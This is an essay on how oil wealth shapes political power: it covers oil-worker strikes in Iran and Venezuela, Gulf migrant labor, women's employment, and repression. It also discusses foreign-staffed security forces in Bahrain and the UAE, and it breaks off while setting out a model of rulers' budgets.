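Oil production needs far fewer workers than coal mining once did. In 1913 Britain mined about 290 million tonnes of coal with 1.1 million miners. Iran pumped roughly the same weight of oil each year before its revolution. The historian Peyman Jafari, in *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*, puts the oil industry's share of Iran's 3.54 million workers at 2.3 percent, or 4.5 percent with subcontractors. That is between about 80,000 and 160,000 people. A tonne of oil also holds about one and a half times as much energy as a tonne of coal, so even counting subcontractors, an Iranian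 oil worker produced about ten times as much energy as a British miner had. Machinery explains part of the gap, since a modern strip mine needs few people too. UPI's *Iran strikers seize building* (1978) reported that oil earned Iran $23 billion a year. That is about $145,000 per worker, including subcontractors.

### Coal, oil and the power to stop a country

In *Carbon democracy*, the political theorist Timothy Mitchell (2009) argues that coal gave workers a kind of power that oil later weakened. He studies the fuels themselves rather than oil revenue, the focus of most research on oil and politics.

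In the late nineteenth century, coal traveled from a few large fields through a few railways, canals and ports to nearly every factory and city. Miners worked underground with little supervision and were quick to strike. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as workers in major industries generally. If railwaymen and dockers joined the miners, a whole country could run short of fuel. Coal strikes in 1889 pushed Kaiser Wilhelm II to drop Bismarck's hard line and support labor reforms. Mitchell argues that the threat of such strikes helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept welfare programs and universal suffrage.

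Oil production needs fewer workers than coal mining because underground pressure brings the oil to the surface, and these workers stay above ground, where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replace railwaymen, and oil-fired ships need no stokers. Tankers can change destination at sea, so if a strike closes one port, buyers can load at another. Mitchell compares the oil network to an electrical grid, which can route around a break, whereas coal moved through a network shaped like a tree, where a break in the trunk stopped everything. Oil also brought few jobs to the places it passed through. Mitchell quotes a Lebanese official of the 1940s who complained that one cotton mill in Tripoli employed four times as many people as the town's oil terminal and refinery together, although two million tons of oil passed through each year. After the Second World War, American planners helped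 shift Western Europe from coal to Middle Eastern oil, partly to weaken its coal miners.

Mitchell's argument about strikes is more convincing than his argument about suffrage. France adopted universal male suffrage in 1848, and Germany used it for national elections from 1871, well before the great coal strikes. The British miners' strike of 1984–85 fits his account of strikes well. The government outlasted the year-long strike partly because it had stockpiled coal and could burn more oil in power stations.

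The flexibility of oil shipping mainly protects countries that buy oil. A strike in Iraq could not black out London, because tankers would load elsewhere, but it could ruin an Iraqi government that had no other large source of income. An oil-funded state may therefore depend more on its oil workers than coal-burning countries did on their miners.

Governments and companies often broke oil strikes by force. In 1948 Iraqi workers shut down K3, a pumping station that supplied fuel to other stations on the pipelines to the Mediterranean. After two weeks the company surrounded the strikers with machine guns and armored cars and cut off their food. They set out to march 250 kilometers to Baghdad, but police trapped them in Fallujah.

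### Iran, 1978–79

The Shah had held on through months of mass demonstrations, and in late September 1978 American military intelligence still expected him to remain in power for another ten years. The first strikes had already begun at the Tehran refinery, and they soon spread to the southern oilfields and the Abadan refinery. According to Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent*, a strike by 37,000 workers that autumn cut production from 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million and cost the government about $60 million a day, or about $1,600 per striker.

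In November many strikers went back to work after the government offered a 22 percent raise and threatened to dismiss them, UPI reported at the time. In December they struck again, now demanding that the Shah leave. Soldiers forced some of them to work at bayonet point, and more than 6,000 quit when officials threatened to dismiss strikers.

The strikes also cut off fuel inside Iran. By early January, production had fallen to about a quarter of the country's own winter consumption. Houses went unheated, drivers waited in long lines, and the shortages reached the ministries and the army. The Shah left the country on January 16, and the monarchy fell on February 11.

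*Linkages of oil and politics* (2019), also by Jafari, argues that strikes on this scale cast doubt on Mitchell's generalization that oil's physical properties make it hard for workers to mobilize. Jafari's argument seems right for producing countries. Iran shows how much oil workers can do, but its strikes were not typical. Jafari knows of no other oil strikes that did so much to determine the outcome of a revolution.

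The strikers did not gain lasting power from their victory. They had committees in each workplace but no strong national organization. In late December Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, set up a committee that persuaded them to restart production for domestic use. By late January this committee oversaw almost the entire industry, including export permits. After the monarchy fell, Khomeini's supporters and their liberal allies organized new elections to the strike committee in Ahwaz, and the share of Marxist delegates fell from 35 to 15 percent. Within a few years the new regime had dissolved the councils through which oil workers had tried to manage their own workplaces.

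### Venezuela, 2002–03

Venezuela's oil workers also stopped most of their country's production, but they lost. In December 2002, managers and staff of PDVSA, the national oil company, joined a general strike meant to force out President Hugo Chávez, who had been replacing the company's executives with political allies. The Los Angeles Times article *Venezuela Strike Pushes Nation Toward Crisis* reported that at least six tanker captains stranded their ships in Lake Maracaibo. So tankers can be a choke point, at least for an exporting country. Output fell from about 3 million barrels a day to as little as 700,000, a drop of roughly three quarters, similar to Iran's in autumn 1978. Oil funded about half of the government's budget.

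The strike lasted 63 days, according to GAO's *Energy Security* (2006), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. Chávez sent troops to take over tankers, wells, refineries and ports, but Reuters' *Venezuela* described soldiers struggling to restart the industry. The government had more success with people who knew the work: retirees, employees who had refused to strike, and contractors from the United States, Europe and Mexico. The World Socialist Web Site (2003), which opposed the strike, reported that executives and white-collar staff had led it while many blue-collar workers stayed on the job.

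By March the huge Paraguaná refinery was running again with 55 percent of its former employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venezuelan Oil Output Close to Normal After Strike* (2003). Five engineers were doing the daily work of 86. The government said national production was back to 3 million barrels a day. Strikers and independent analysts put it at about 2 million, but even that was enough to keep Chávez in office.

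Chávez's firings weakened Venezuela's oil industry. They removed 75 percent of PDVSA's engineers and 70 percent of its research scientists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venezuela’s Oil Workers Moving On*. Sand had also filled many wells during the shutdown. An analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high hurdles* estimated that the country had permanently lost 400,000 barrels a day of production. Average output fell from 3.1 million barrels a day in 2001 to 2.6 million in 2005. Experts who spoke to GAO blamed the loss of skilled staff and underinvestment that had begun in the early 1990s.

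The Iranian strikers had much broader support. Blue-collar and white-collar oil workers struck together, other industries were on strike too, and by February the army would no longer defend the monarchy. Venezuela was divided over Chávez, and the oil company's workforce split. *How Venezuelan Outlasted His Foes* (Forero 2003) reports that the army ignored calls to revolt. With so many differences between only two cases, nobody can say how much each difference mattered. My best guess is that the outcome depended mainly on whether the government could find enough people able and willing to do the work before it ran out of money, fuel or soldiers.

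### Foreign workers and state employees in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies have built economies around workers they can replace. Saudi Arabia had strikes in the 1950s. In July 1956, its oil workers called a general strike and demanded a constitution, unions and political parties. Aramco, then American-owned, identified the leaders to the Saudi security forces, who imprisoned or deported them.

Foreigners make up roughly three quarters of the workforce in Saudi Arabia, more than four fifths in Kuwait, and about nine tenths or more in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Most come from South and Southeast Asia or from poorer Arab countries. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a foreigner's right to live in the country depends on an employer. Workers who walk out can lose that right, and their employers can report them to the police for "absconding". Qatar in 2020 and Saudi Arabia in 2021 made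 it easier to change jobs without the employer's consent, though Saudi Arabia excluded domestic workers. Kuwait tightened its rules in 2025 by requiring foreigners in private companies to get their employer's approval before leaving the country.

Most employed citizens in the richest Gulf states work for the government. In the 2010s, very oil-rich countries averaged more than two citizens in public jobs for every one in a private job. Other countries typically have one public employee for every four or five private ones. Private employers prefer foreigners, who accept lower pay and cannot easily quit.

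In most countries, workers and business owners fight over wages but share an interest in companies doing well, because companies provide jobs and tax revenue. In the 2014 book *The Wages of Oil*, Michael Herb argues that this shared interest is largely missing in Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Suppose a Kuwaiti developer opens a profitable hotel, hires 500 foreigners and pays almost no tax. A Kuwaiti who works in a ministry gets little benefit from the hotel and has to put up with more traffic, and would rather the government spent money on salaries than on a road to the hotel.

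Herb uses this to explain why Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates developed so differently. Kuwait's elected parliament gave state employees a way to claim oil money and obstruct business projects. The ruling families of the Emirates faced no such parliament and had large business interests themselves. They promoted a boom, most visibly in Dubai, that brought in so many foreigners that citizens became a small minority.

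Oil may also make rich businesspeople less of a threat to rulers. In *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?*, Cammett, Diwan and Leber (2019) argue that citizens who already receive a lot of oil money have little reason to join a rebellion, even if a wealthy businessman is willing to finance it. They expect rulers with less oil per person, as in Iraq or Algeria, to hold private business back. Their evidence is mostly descriptive, but the argument fits the Gulf, where rulers have let companies flourish.

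Saudi Arabia has been trying to change the division of labor by making companies hire citizens, and more than 2 million Saudis now have private-sector jobs. If Herb is right, that should gradually give more Saudis a reason to care whether companies succeed.

The Gulf economies would stop without foreign workers, yet these workers have no vote and no realistic path to citizenship, and governments can replace any particular group of them. In 1990, after Yemen declined to back the coalition against Iraq, Saudi Arabia changed its residence rules and about 800,000 Yemenis had to leave. Kuwait lost most of its roughly 400,000 Palestinians during the Iraqi occupation and the expulsions that followed it. Both countries recruited replacements from elsewhere. Construction workers in Dubai held large strikes in 2006 and 2007, although striking was illegal. Some won small raises, while others faced deportation.

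Migrants' home governments have sometimes had more success. The Philippines stopped sending workers to Kuwait in 2018 after the murder of a Filipina maid, and Kuwait signed an agreement on their treatment within months. The agreement improved the workers' protections on paper but gave them no say in how Kuwait is governed.

### Women's work and women's political influence

Work can also give people political power by bringing them together, even if they never strike. In *Oil, Islam, and Women*, Ross (2008) argues that oil reduces women's political influence by keeping them out of paid jobs.

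The argument starts with *Dutch disease*. Oil exports raise the real value of the local currency, which makes imports cheaper and other exports more expensive. Farms and factories that compete with foreign producers shrink, while construction and local services grow. In many developing countries, women work mostly on farms and in export factories, especially those making clothes, and employers keep them out of construction and much of retail. An oil boom therefore eliminates jobs held by women, and the new jobs go to men. Men's higher wages and government benefits also make a second income less necessary. With fewer women meeting at work, fewer organize, and the government has less reason to listen to them.

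Using data from 169 countries for 1960 to 2002, Ross found that women's share of the workforce tended to fall after oil income rose, although the main model explained less than 1 percent of the yearly changes within countries. Ross also compared women's share of parliamentary seats across countries in 2002. An extra $1,280 of oil income per person, after production costs, was associated with a share about 2 percentage points lower, or about a sixth of the 12.5 percent average. Accounting for women's share of the workforce reduced the estimated effect of oil by about 30 percent, which suggests that jobs are only part of the explanation.

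Ross's comparison of three North African countries illustrates the mechanism. France ruled all three until the 1950s or 1960s, and each is at least 97 percent Muslim.

| Around 2003 | Algeria | Morocco | Tunisia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil income per person, after costs | $937 | $0 | $61 |
| Textile and clothing exports per person | $0.09 | $94 | $287 |
| Women's share of nonfarm workforce | about 12% | 33.5% | not available |
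| Women's share of seats in parliament | 6.2% | 10.8% | 22.8% |

Morocco began promoting textile exports in 1969 to create jobs for men. Companies hired unmarried women instead because they could pay them less, and by 1980 women made up 75 percent of the textile workforce. The number of women's organizations grew from 5 in 1970 to 32 in 1984. In the early 1990s a coalition that included labor unions collected more than a million signatures for changes to family law. The king agreed to modest reforms, and larger ones followed a decade later, along with an informal quota for women in parliament.

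Critics think Ross gives religion and culture too little weight. *Oil, Islam, Women, and Geography* (Groh 2012) reexamined the data and concluded that they do not show that oil lowers female employment, and that an important role for Islam fits them at least as well. Norris's *Mecca or Oil?* used surveys from 75 to 83 societies and found that religious tradition influenced attitudes toward gender equality more than oil income or women's employment did.

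Ross's North African comparison partly answers this, because religion can't easily explain differences between three Muslim countries. But the countries also differ in other ways. Tunisia's first president gave women much greater equality in marriage soon after independence, before the textile industry took off, and Algeria had a civil war in the 1990s. Norris's surveys are better evidence of what people believe than of who has a job. Oil and religion probably both matter, but this evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

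Recent changes in the Gulf suggest that government policy matters a lot too. The share of Saudi women who were working or looking for work rose from under 20 percent in 2017 to about 35 percent in the mid-2020s, while the country remained Muslim and rich in oil. The government had let women drive, loosened the rules that put them under male guardians, and pressed companies to hire citizens. In the United Arab Emirates, a presidential decree has reserved half the seats in the advisory council for women since 2019. The council can't pass laws, so the number of women on it is a poor measure of their political influence.

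### Work compared with taxes

Oil weakens citizens' power as taxpayers more reliably than their power as workers. When oil funds the government, a tax boycott loses most of its force, but a strike can still be very effective, mainly for the few people who produce the oil. In Iran, 37,000 oil workers could cost the state $60 million a day by striking, whereas a tax boycott on that scale would have needed millions of people to take part.

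This power is strong, but few workers hold it. A small workforce is easier to buy off or replace, and its members may want something quite different from what other citizens want. In April 2016, Kuwaiti oil workers struck over planned cuts to their own pay. They did not ask for anyone else to have more say in government. Production fell from about 2.8 million barrels a day to 1.1 million, but the workers went back after three days without winning concessions.

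Most other citizens in the richest Gulf states have little of this kind of power. Teachers and nurses can disrupt daily life by striking, but the government loses no revenue when they do. If it hired them mainly as a way to share oil money, it can lose very little at all. Migrants do much of the essential work and have even less political power, so doing necessary work is not enough to give workers power. Workers also need to be hard to replace, free to organize and secure in their right to stay.

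The evidence for this comes mostly from individual countries, and none of it is experimental. Still, the Gulf shows that citizens can have political power even when the state doesn't need them as taxpayers or workers. Herb traces Kuwait's strong parliament largely to 1961, when Iraq claimed the newly independent country and the emir needed his people's support. Kuwaitis kept that parliament, with interruptions, for about sixty years. When the emir suspended it in 2024, they had few taxes to withhold, and most did not have jobs in which a strike could stop the economy.

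## Repression and foreign-staffed security forces

Oil could make a government more repressive by paying for soldiers, police and informers. It could also reduce what a ruler loses by harming people, because the government loses no tax revenue when people who pay no tax go to prison or flee abroad.

Even where people do pay tax, a government loses little revenue directly by jailing some of them. Suppose 5 million people each pay $3,000 a year and the government jails 10,000 of them. It loses $30 million out of $15 billion, or 0.2 percent, which would hardly deter a frightened ruler. The loss becomes serious only if the arrests change how everyone else behaves. If the other taxpayers started hiding a tenth of their income, the government would lose about $1.5 billion. Not needing taxes should therefore matter most for widespread, indiscriminate repression, since nearly any government can arrest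 a few opposition leaders without losing much revenue.

### Oil and human rights abuse

In *A political economy of human rights*, DeMeritt and Young (2013) tested whether oil is associated with more violations of *personal integrity rights*, meaning killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment by the state. They covered 141 countries from 1977 to 1999 and scored abuse from 0 to 8 (worst). They controlled for democracy, income, population, war, violent dissent and the previous year's abuse.

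Countries that got more than a third of their export revenue from fuel were about 10 percentage points more likely than similar countries to score 4 or worse. Nearly all of that increase was in the middle of the scale, and the chance of the worst score rose by only 0.1 percentage points. DeMeritt and Young suggest that rulers hold back from extreme violence because it provokes revolt later, and that oil does nothing to reduce that risk.

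Moving from the lowest oil and gas income per person in the data to the highest raised the chance of a score of 5 or worse by about 41 percentage points, but few countries are near the top of that range. The result was also fragile, because once the model gave the Middle East and North Africa its own baseline, income per person had a statistically significant effect on only one of three measures of abuse. The simpler measure of fuel exports still affected all three. The models did not compare each country with its own past and included no measure of taxation, so they can't separate the effect of not needing taxpayers from the effect of having money for police.

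Other evidence suggests that the link between oil and repression is not simple. An analysis of 88 authoritarian countries from 1981 to 2006 found that oil wealth did not change how much repression rulers used, whether or not they faced unrest. Bader and Daxecker (2015), in *A Chinese Resource Curse?*, argue that dependence on oil exports to the United States harms human rights more than dependence on exports to China. A dollar from either buyer reduces a ruler's need for taxes equally, so if they are right, something besides revenue is involved, perhaps the buyer's diplomatic protection.

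Oil may have a clearer effect on whether repression works. Girod, Stewart and Walters (2018), in *Mass protests and the resource curse*, studied protest movements around the world from 1945 to 2006 and found that force was more likely to end them in oil-rich autocracies. In autocracies with little oil, force more often led to larger protests. They argue that oil-rich rulers can withstand criticism at home and abroad, so protesters go home because they expect the violence to continue. Pinckney (2020), in *Curving the Resource Curse*, adds that oil seems to suppress major nonviolent movements only at relatively high levels, which would exclude many moderate producers.

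### Military spending and coup-proofing

Oil-funded autocracies spend heavily on their armed forces. *World Military Expenditure 2025* (2026), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, puts military spending in 2025 at 8.8 percent of GDP in Algeria, 6.5 percent in Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan, 5.7 percent in Oman and 4.7 percent in Kuwait. The world average was 2.5 percent, according to Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026). But Israel, Armenia and Jordan, which export little or no oil, also rank among the ten highest spenders by share of GDP, so dangerous neighbors explain part of the pattern.

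*Oil and autocratic regime survival* links oil income to military spending across 230 autocratic regimes between 1947 and 2007, even after accounting for population, GDP per person and international wars. Oil discoveries give better evidence that oil causes the spending, because finding oil is partly luck. Cotet and Tsui (2013), in *Oil and Conflict*, found that discoveries raised military spending in nondemocratic countries. King's College London's *Discovery of oil and gas can perpetuate 'resource curse' in developing countries* (2020) reports that the economist Pierre-Louis Vézina found arms imports rose by 25 percent in the five years after a large oil or gas discovery, and by 51 percent if the oil price reached $80 a barrel.

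Fighter jets are of little use for controlling protests, and a stronger army can threaten the ruler who pays for it. Rulers therefore practice *coup-proofing*, which means organizing the armed forces so that they cannot or will not overthrow the ruler. They set up rival forces that watch each other, give commands to relatives, and recruit from groups that would lose if the regime fell. Saudi Arabia long kept its National Guard separate from the army, recruited it from tribes loyal to the royal family, and put it under a different prince. This protected the monarchy from its soldiers and the princes from one another until Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman removed the Guard's commander in 2017.

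Studies disagree on whether oil money protects rulers from coups by their own officers. Cotet and Tsui found no relationship between oil wealth and coup attempts. Other researchers have found more attempts in oil-rich states, but no more successful ones. *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?* finds that when oil prices jumped, coups became more likely in countries with mostly onshore oil and less likely in those with mostly offshore oil. A plausible reason is that onshore oil leads governments to build up an army, which can then turn on the ruler. These findings weaken the suggestion in *Oil and autocratic regime survival* that military spending protects oil-rich autocrats from rivals. How a ruler organizes and recruits the forces probably matters more than how much the ruler spends on them.

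### Why rulers hire outsiders

A local soldier facing a crowd may have relatives in it, may agree with it, and will have to live among its survivors if the regime falls. Many of the Shah's conscripts deserted in the winter of 1978–79. A foreign soldier has no relatives in the crowd and depends on the ruler for a job and usually for the right to stay, both of which are lost if the ruler falls. Foreigners are also unlikely to lead coups, because they might capture a palace but would have no local following to help them govern. Rulers relied on foreign troops long before oil. In August 1792, when Louis XVI could no longer trust French troops to defend him, several hundred of his Swiss Guards died defending the Tuileries palace, but they did not save the monarchy.

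The political scientist Zoltan Barany drew on more than 150 interviews for a Carnegie Endowment article on Gulf armies (2020). He reported that more than 99 percent of the foreigners in these armies had left their own country's service and signed individual contracts, rather than coming on loan from their governments. Most were Sunni Muslims from the Arab world and South Asia. Jordanians, whom Gulf armies value for their training, often served as sergeants, while Moroccans, Yemenis and Syrians served in the lower ranks. Officers were nearly always citizens.

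Many foreign soldiers would never be sent to confront protesters. Kuwait's Bangladeshi brigade, for example, handles only supplies, maintenance and other support, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The share of foreigners in an army is therefore a poor guide to how many foreigners would be asked to shoot protesters.

### How Bahrain came to have a foreign police force

Bahrain has relied on foreigners to staff its security forces more openly than its neighbors have. The ruling Al Khalifa family is Sunni and most citizens are Shia. Bahrain's own oilfield is small and old, but around 2011 oil and gas still supplied more than four fifths of government revenue. Much of that revenue came from an offshore field that Aramco operates and whose output Saudi Arabia shares with Bahrain.

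Bahrain had foreign police before an American company found oil there in 1932. Lutfi's *The Baloch Network behind Bahrain's Regime Stability* dates the practice to 1923, when the rulers wanted a standing force and asked Britain, their protector, to bring a unit from Muscat in Oman. Most of its men were Baloch, from a region now divided between Iran, Pakistan and Afghanistan. Within months the authorities dismissed most of them for failing medical and background checks, then asked those who remained to find replacements. In 1926 one of the Baloch soldiers attacked and wounded the senior British official on the island. British officers continued to run internal security for decades. Charles Belgrave, the ruler's adviser from 1926 to 1957, commanded the police, and Ian Henderson, who had helped suppress the Mau Mau revolt in Kenya, headed state security from 1966 to 1998.

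Oil therefore did not cause Bahrain to hire foreign police, though oil revenue later paid for many more of them. Lutfi found that the recruiting still worked much as it had in 1923. The most important recruiters were low-ranking soldiers, including drivers, cooks and gardeners at the homes of senior officers. Their commanders listened to them, and they knew Baloch families around the Indian Ocean. Bahrain could use them to hire Persian-speaking Baloch from Iran when it worried about Iranian spies, or Arabic-speaking Baloch from elsewhere in the Gulf when it wanted the army to seem more Arab.

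### The uprising of 2011

Protests began in Bahrain on February 14, 2011, three days after the fall of Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak. Crowds occupied the Pearl Roundabout in the capital, Manama, and demanded an elected government; some later called for an end to the monarchy. Before dawn on February 17, police attacked the camp and killed four people. The next day soldiers fired on marchers. The government then pulled its forces back, the protesters returned, and for about three weeks the crown prince tried to arrange talks.

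On March 14 around 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 Emirati police entered Bahrain as part of a joint Gulf force. The king declared a state of emergency the next day, and on March 16 Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout. An international commission that the king later appointed counted 35 deaths by mid-April, including five members of the security forces. It concluded that torture had killed five detainees. Unions had called a general strike in March, and employers and ministries responded by dismissing more than 4,000 people.

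The foreign troops guarded important sites rather than doing the fighting, and the commission found no evidence that they had abused anyone. Their presence freed Bahraini units for the crackdown and signaled to protesters that Saudi Arabia would not let the monarchy fall. Barany reports in *The Bahrain Defence Force* that the army also played only a minimal part in suppressing the uprising, and that the National Guard and the police did most of it. Bahrain then sought more recruits for those two forces.

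That March, Pakistani newspapers carried advertisements for former soldiers, riot-control instructors and military police to join Bahrain's National Guard. According to Al Jazeera's *Pakistani troops aid Bahrain's crackdown*, at least 2,500 former servicemen went to Bahrain over the next two months, enlarging the National Guard and riot police by as much as half. A foundation with close ties to Pakistan's military handled the recruitment. Most of these men must have arrived after the government regained the roundabout on March 16, but they helped it keep control during the months of night raids and smaller protests that followed.

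### How many of Bahrain's forces are foreign

Bahrain publishes no usable figures, and estimates vary greatly in quality. Shanahan (2014), in *Pakistan's guns for hire in the Gulf*, cites press reports of 10,000 Pakistanis in the security forces, including a fifth of the air force. Opalo, in *A Look at Contract Foreign Soldiers Among Gulf States*, quotes Barany's figure of 18 percent for the air force.

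| Estimate | Where it comes from | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| 64 percent of National Security Agency staff were foreign in 2009 | Barany, for the Carnegie Endowment; it seems to go back to a staff list that Bahraini activists said they had obtained | Precise, but unconfirmed and limited to one intelligence agency |
| At least 2,500 Pakistani ex-servicemen hired in spring 2011 | Unnamed sources of Al Jazeera | Good on the hiring, since the advertisements were public; approximate on the number |
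| At least 30 percent of the security forces were Pakistani in 2011 | The activist Nabeel Rajab, in Al Jazeera | An informed guess by an opponent of the government |
| 10,000 Pakistanis in the security forces by 2014 | Press reports in Shanahan | Possible; Pakistan's prime minister denied supplying troops, but private contracts would not contradict that |
| About 40 percent of the army's rank and file are Baloch | "Some estimates", in Lutfi | Weak, and some of these men are now citizens |
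| Nearly all of the rank and file are foreign | The exiled sociologist Abdulhadi Khalaf, in the Carnegie Endowment | Khalaf gives no source; probably too high |

These figures can't be added or averaged, because "Baloch" and "Pakistani" overlap and each estimate covers different forces. Bahrain has also given citizenship to many Sunni recruits, who are then no longer counted as foreigners. The evidence is good enough to say that foreigners form a large part of the lower ranks and that Shia citizens are largely shut out of them, but not to give an exact share of foreigners.

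### Tunisia, Egypt and Libya

Two other Arab rulers lost power early in 2011 when armies of their own citizens did not save them. Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had guarded against coups by keeping the army small and poor and relying on the police. When protests overwhelmed the police, the army had little reason to rescue him, and he fled on January 14. There is little evidence for the popular story that the army chief had refused an order to shoot. In Egypt the police lost control of the streets on January 28. Three days later the army, most of whose soldiers were conscripts, announced that it would not use force against the protesters. Mubarak resigned on February 11, and the generals took over.

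Girod and colleagues contrast these two cases with Bahrain, where repression worked. The contrast fits their theory, but it supports only limited conclusions about foreign soldiers. Egypt's generals had large business interests and disliked the plan for Mubarak's son to succeed him. In August 2013, Egyptian forces killed more than 800 people in a day while clearing protest camps set up by supporters of a president the army had overthrown. Soldiers and police will fire on fellow citizens when their commanders want them to and enough of them see the crowd as an enemy.

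Libya had far more oil per person than Bahrain, but its ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, was overthrown. He had deliberately kept the regular army weak and given the best weapons to units under his sons. In February 2011 much of the army in the east changed sides, while the family's brigades kept fighting. Qaddafi also used fighters from the Sahel, many of them Tuareg from Mali and Niger, some of whom had served him for decades. Their numbers are very uncertain. Rebels accused many black Libyans and African migrants of being mercenaries, and killed some who were not.

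Those fighters could not make up for the loss of the eastern half of the country or for NATO's air campaign, which began in March. Rebels took Tripoli in August and killed Qaddafi in October. Foreign governments intervened to support the ruler in Bahrain but to oppose the ruler in Libya, which may explain the different outcomes better than anything about the men either ruler hired.

### The foreign units of the United Arab Emirates

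The United Arab Emirates has hired foreigners mostly for wars abroad, although it planned to use some at home. In May 2011 The New York Times reported that Abu Dhabi had paid $529 million for a battalion of 800 foreign troops, organized by Erik Prince, founder of the American security company Blackwater. The battalion might be used to guard pipelines and to put down unrest in workers' camps or pro-democracy revolts by citizens. Many of the men were Colombians. Prince reportedly refused to hire Muslims because he thought they might not kill other Muslims. Bahrain, by contrast, preferred Sunni recruits to police a Shia population. No large revolt followed in the Emirates, so it is unknown how the battalion would have performed against one.

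In 2015 the United Arab Emirates sent several hundred Latin American soldiers to Yemen, where it was fighting alongside Saudi Arabia against the Houthi movement. Barany, in a Carnegie Endowment article, also mentions soldiers from Sudan, Somalia and the United States on that side of the war, and Bangladeshis who put up tents and carried water for Emirati troops. Opalo discusses reports that by early 2020 Sudanese men were complaining that recruiters had deceived or pressured them into fighting.

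Hundreds of Colombians have fought in Sudan's civil war for the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting the army. In December 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a network that had recruited them. Journalists and United Nations experts have traced supplies for the Rapid Support Forces to the Emirates, which denies supporting the group. In Yemen, the Emirates had spent years arming and paying southern separatists. In late December 2025, after a confrontation with Saudi Arabia, it announced that it would withdraw its remaining troops. Within about two weeks, Saudi-backed forces had driven the separatists from much of the territory they had recently taken.

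### Conscription

Qatar was the first of the three Gulf monarchies that introduced or revived a draft in the 2010s. Its cabinet approved a national service bill in November 2013, and in March 2014 the emir issued the law, which initially required three or four months of service. The Emirates followed later that year, requiring nine months of service from men who had finished high school and two years from those who had not. Kuwait passed a law in 2015 to bring back the draft it had ended in 2001, and called up the first men a few years later.

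The governments introduced conscription partly for military reasons. Iran and its allies seemed more dangerous after 2011, and Gulf rulers doubted that the United States would always defend them. But a few months' training produces few useful soldiers, and the governments talked at least as much about discipline, fitness and national loyalty as about defence. Young men who expected an undemanding state job would spend time in barracks with men from other tribes and towns. Conscription also let governments ask something of citizens who received a great deal from the state. Bahrain has not introduced a draft, probably because it would have to train large numbers of young Shia men as soldiers.

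In parts of Europe, conscription strengthened the case for extending the vote. Swedish reformers campaigned under the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote", and Sweden gave nearly all men the vote in 1909, eight years after it introduced universal conscription. Conscription in the Gulf has brought no comparable gain. In 2024, Qatar abolished its legislative elections and Kuwait suspended its parliament. In the Emirates, the number of people allowed to vote for half of the advisory council rose from fewer than 7,000 in 2006 to 129,000 in 2011, before conscription began, and to nearly 399,000 in 2023, but the council gained no power over laws.

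One reason is that these governments do not depend on conscripts to survive in the way Sweden expected to. The drafts are small, American bases provide much of the deterrence, and foreign soldiers still serve. According to the Carnegie Endowment article, hired soldiers are "here to stay" despite conscription and weaker oil revenues.

### The limits of hired force

Hired soldiers are loyal to their employer but can also bargain with it, a problem that automated security might remove. Soon after the 2011 uprising, a group of newly recruited Pakistanis in Bahrain's army protested for better pay. According to Lutfi, commanders rounded up the protesters, put more than 400 of them on a flight home, and asked their longest-serving foreign soldiers to find more reliable men. The episode ended well for the government because few soldiers were involved and the streets were under control. The same protest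 during an uprising would have been far more dangerous.

Besides paying wages, a government that replaces soldiers in large batches also has to train the new men, and units whose members keep changing fight badly together. Bahrain has partly avoided this by letting Baloch soldiers settle, marry and become citizens. That makes them more dependable, but it also gradually turns them into locals with neighbors and relatives in the country.

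Foreign police give the opposition another grievance. Unemployed Shia citizens in Bahrain saw the state hire abroad for jobs it would not give them, and many regarded the grants of citizenship as an attempt to change the country's religious balance. During the 2011 protests, crowds chanted at the police in Urdu because many of the officers spoke no Arabic. Rajab told Al Jazeera that Pakistani laborers who had nothing to do with the crackdown were being attacked because of it.

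A country that supplies soldiers can also cut off the supply. In the 1970s, Pakistan's war against Baloch separatists sharply reduced recruitment from Balochistan, and Bahrain had to look for Baloch living elsewhere. Pakistan has a long border with Iran and does not want to become its enemy. In April 2015, when Saudi Arabia asked for troops, ships and aircraft for the war in Yemen, Pakistan's parliament voted to stay neutral, despite years of Saudi aid. Gulf rulers can still hire retired Pakistani soldiers individually, but they can't count on Pakistan to send its army.

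## Why some oil rulers share the money and others do not

Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned almost the same natural resource rent per person between 1995 and 2014, just over $8,000 a year. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and both were still ruled in 2014 by the autocrats who took power that decade. In Oman, under Sultan Qaboos, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, under President Teodoro Obiang, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed poor while a small circle around the president controlled the oil money.

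In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) use this contrast to ask why some oil-rich rulers provide for their people and others don't. The comparison is a little unfair to Obiang, because Oman has exported oil since 1967 and Equatorial Guinea became a major producer only in the mid-1990s. Still, by 2010 Obiang had received large oil income for about fifteen years, enough time to open clinics and vaccinate children. Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so that alone cannot explain why the two treated their people so differently.

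### Neglect and co-optation

Several formal models predict that a ruler with oil will neglect the population. In a 2004 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier, a thieving ruler survives by dividing the opposition. Two groups must act together to remove the ruler. If one group proposes this, the ruler punishes it and offers the other a large reward for refusing. Both groups expect this, so neither tries, and the ruler rarely has to pay. Oil makes the offer believable because the ruler can pay even if the rest of the economy has collapsed.

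Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, start from the ruler's budget. A leader needs the support of a certain number of people, who may be a few generals or half the electorate, and keeps whatever money is left after paying for their support:

money left for the leader = oil income + taxes − public goods − (number of essential supporters × reward for each)

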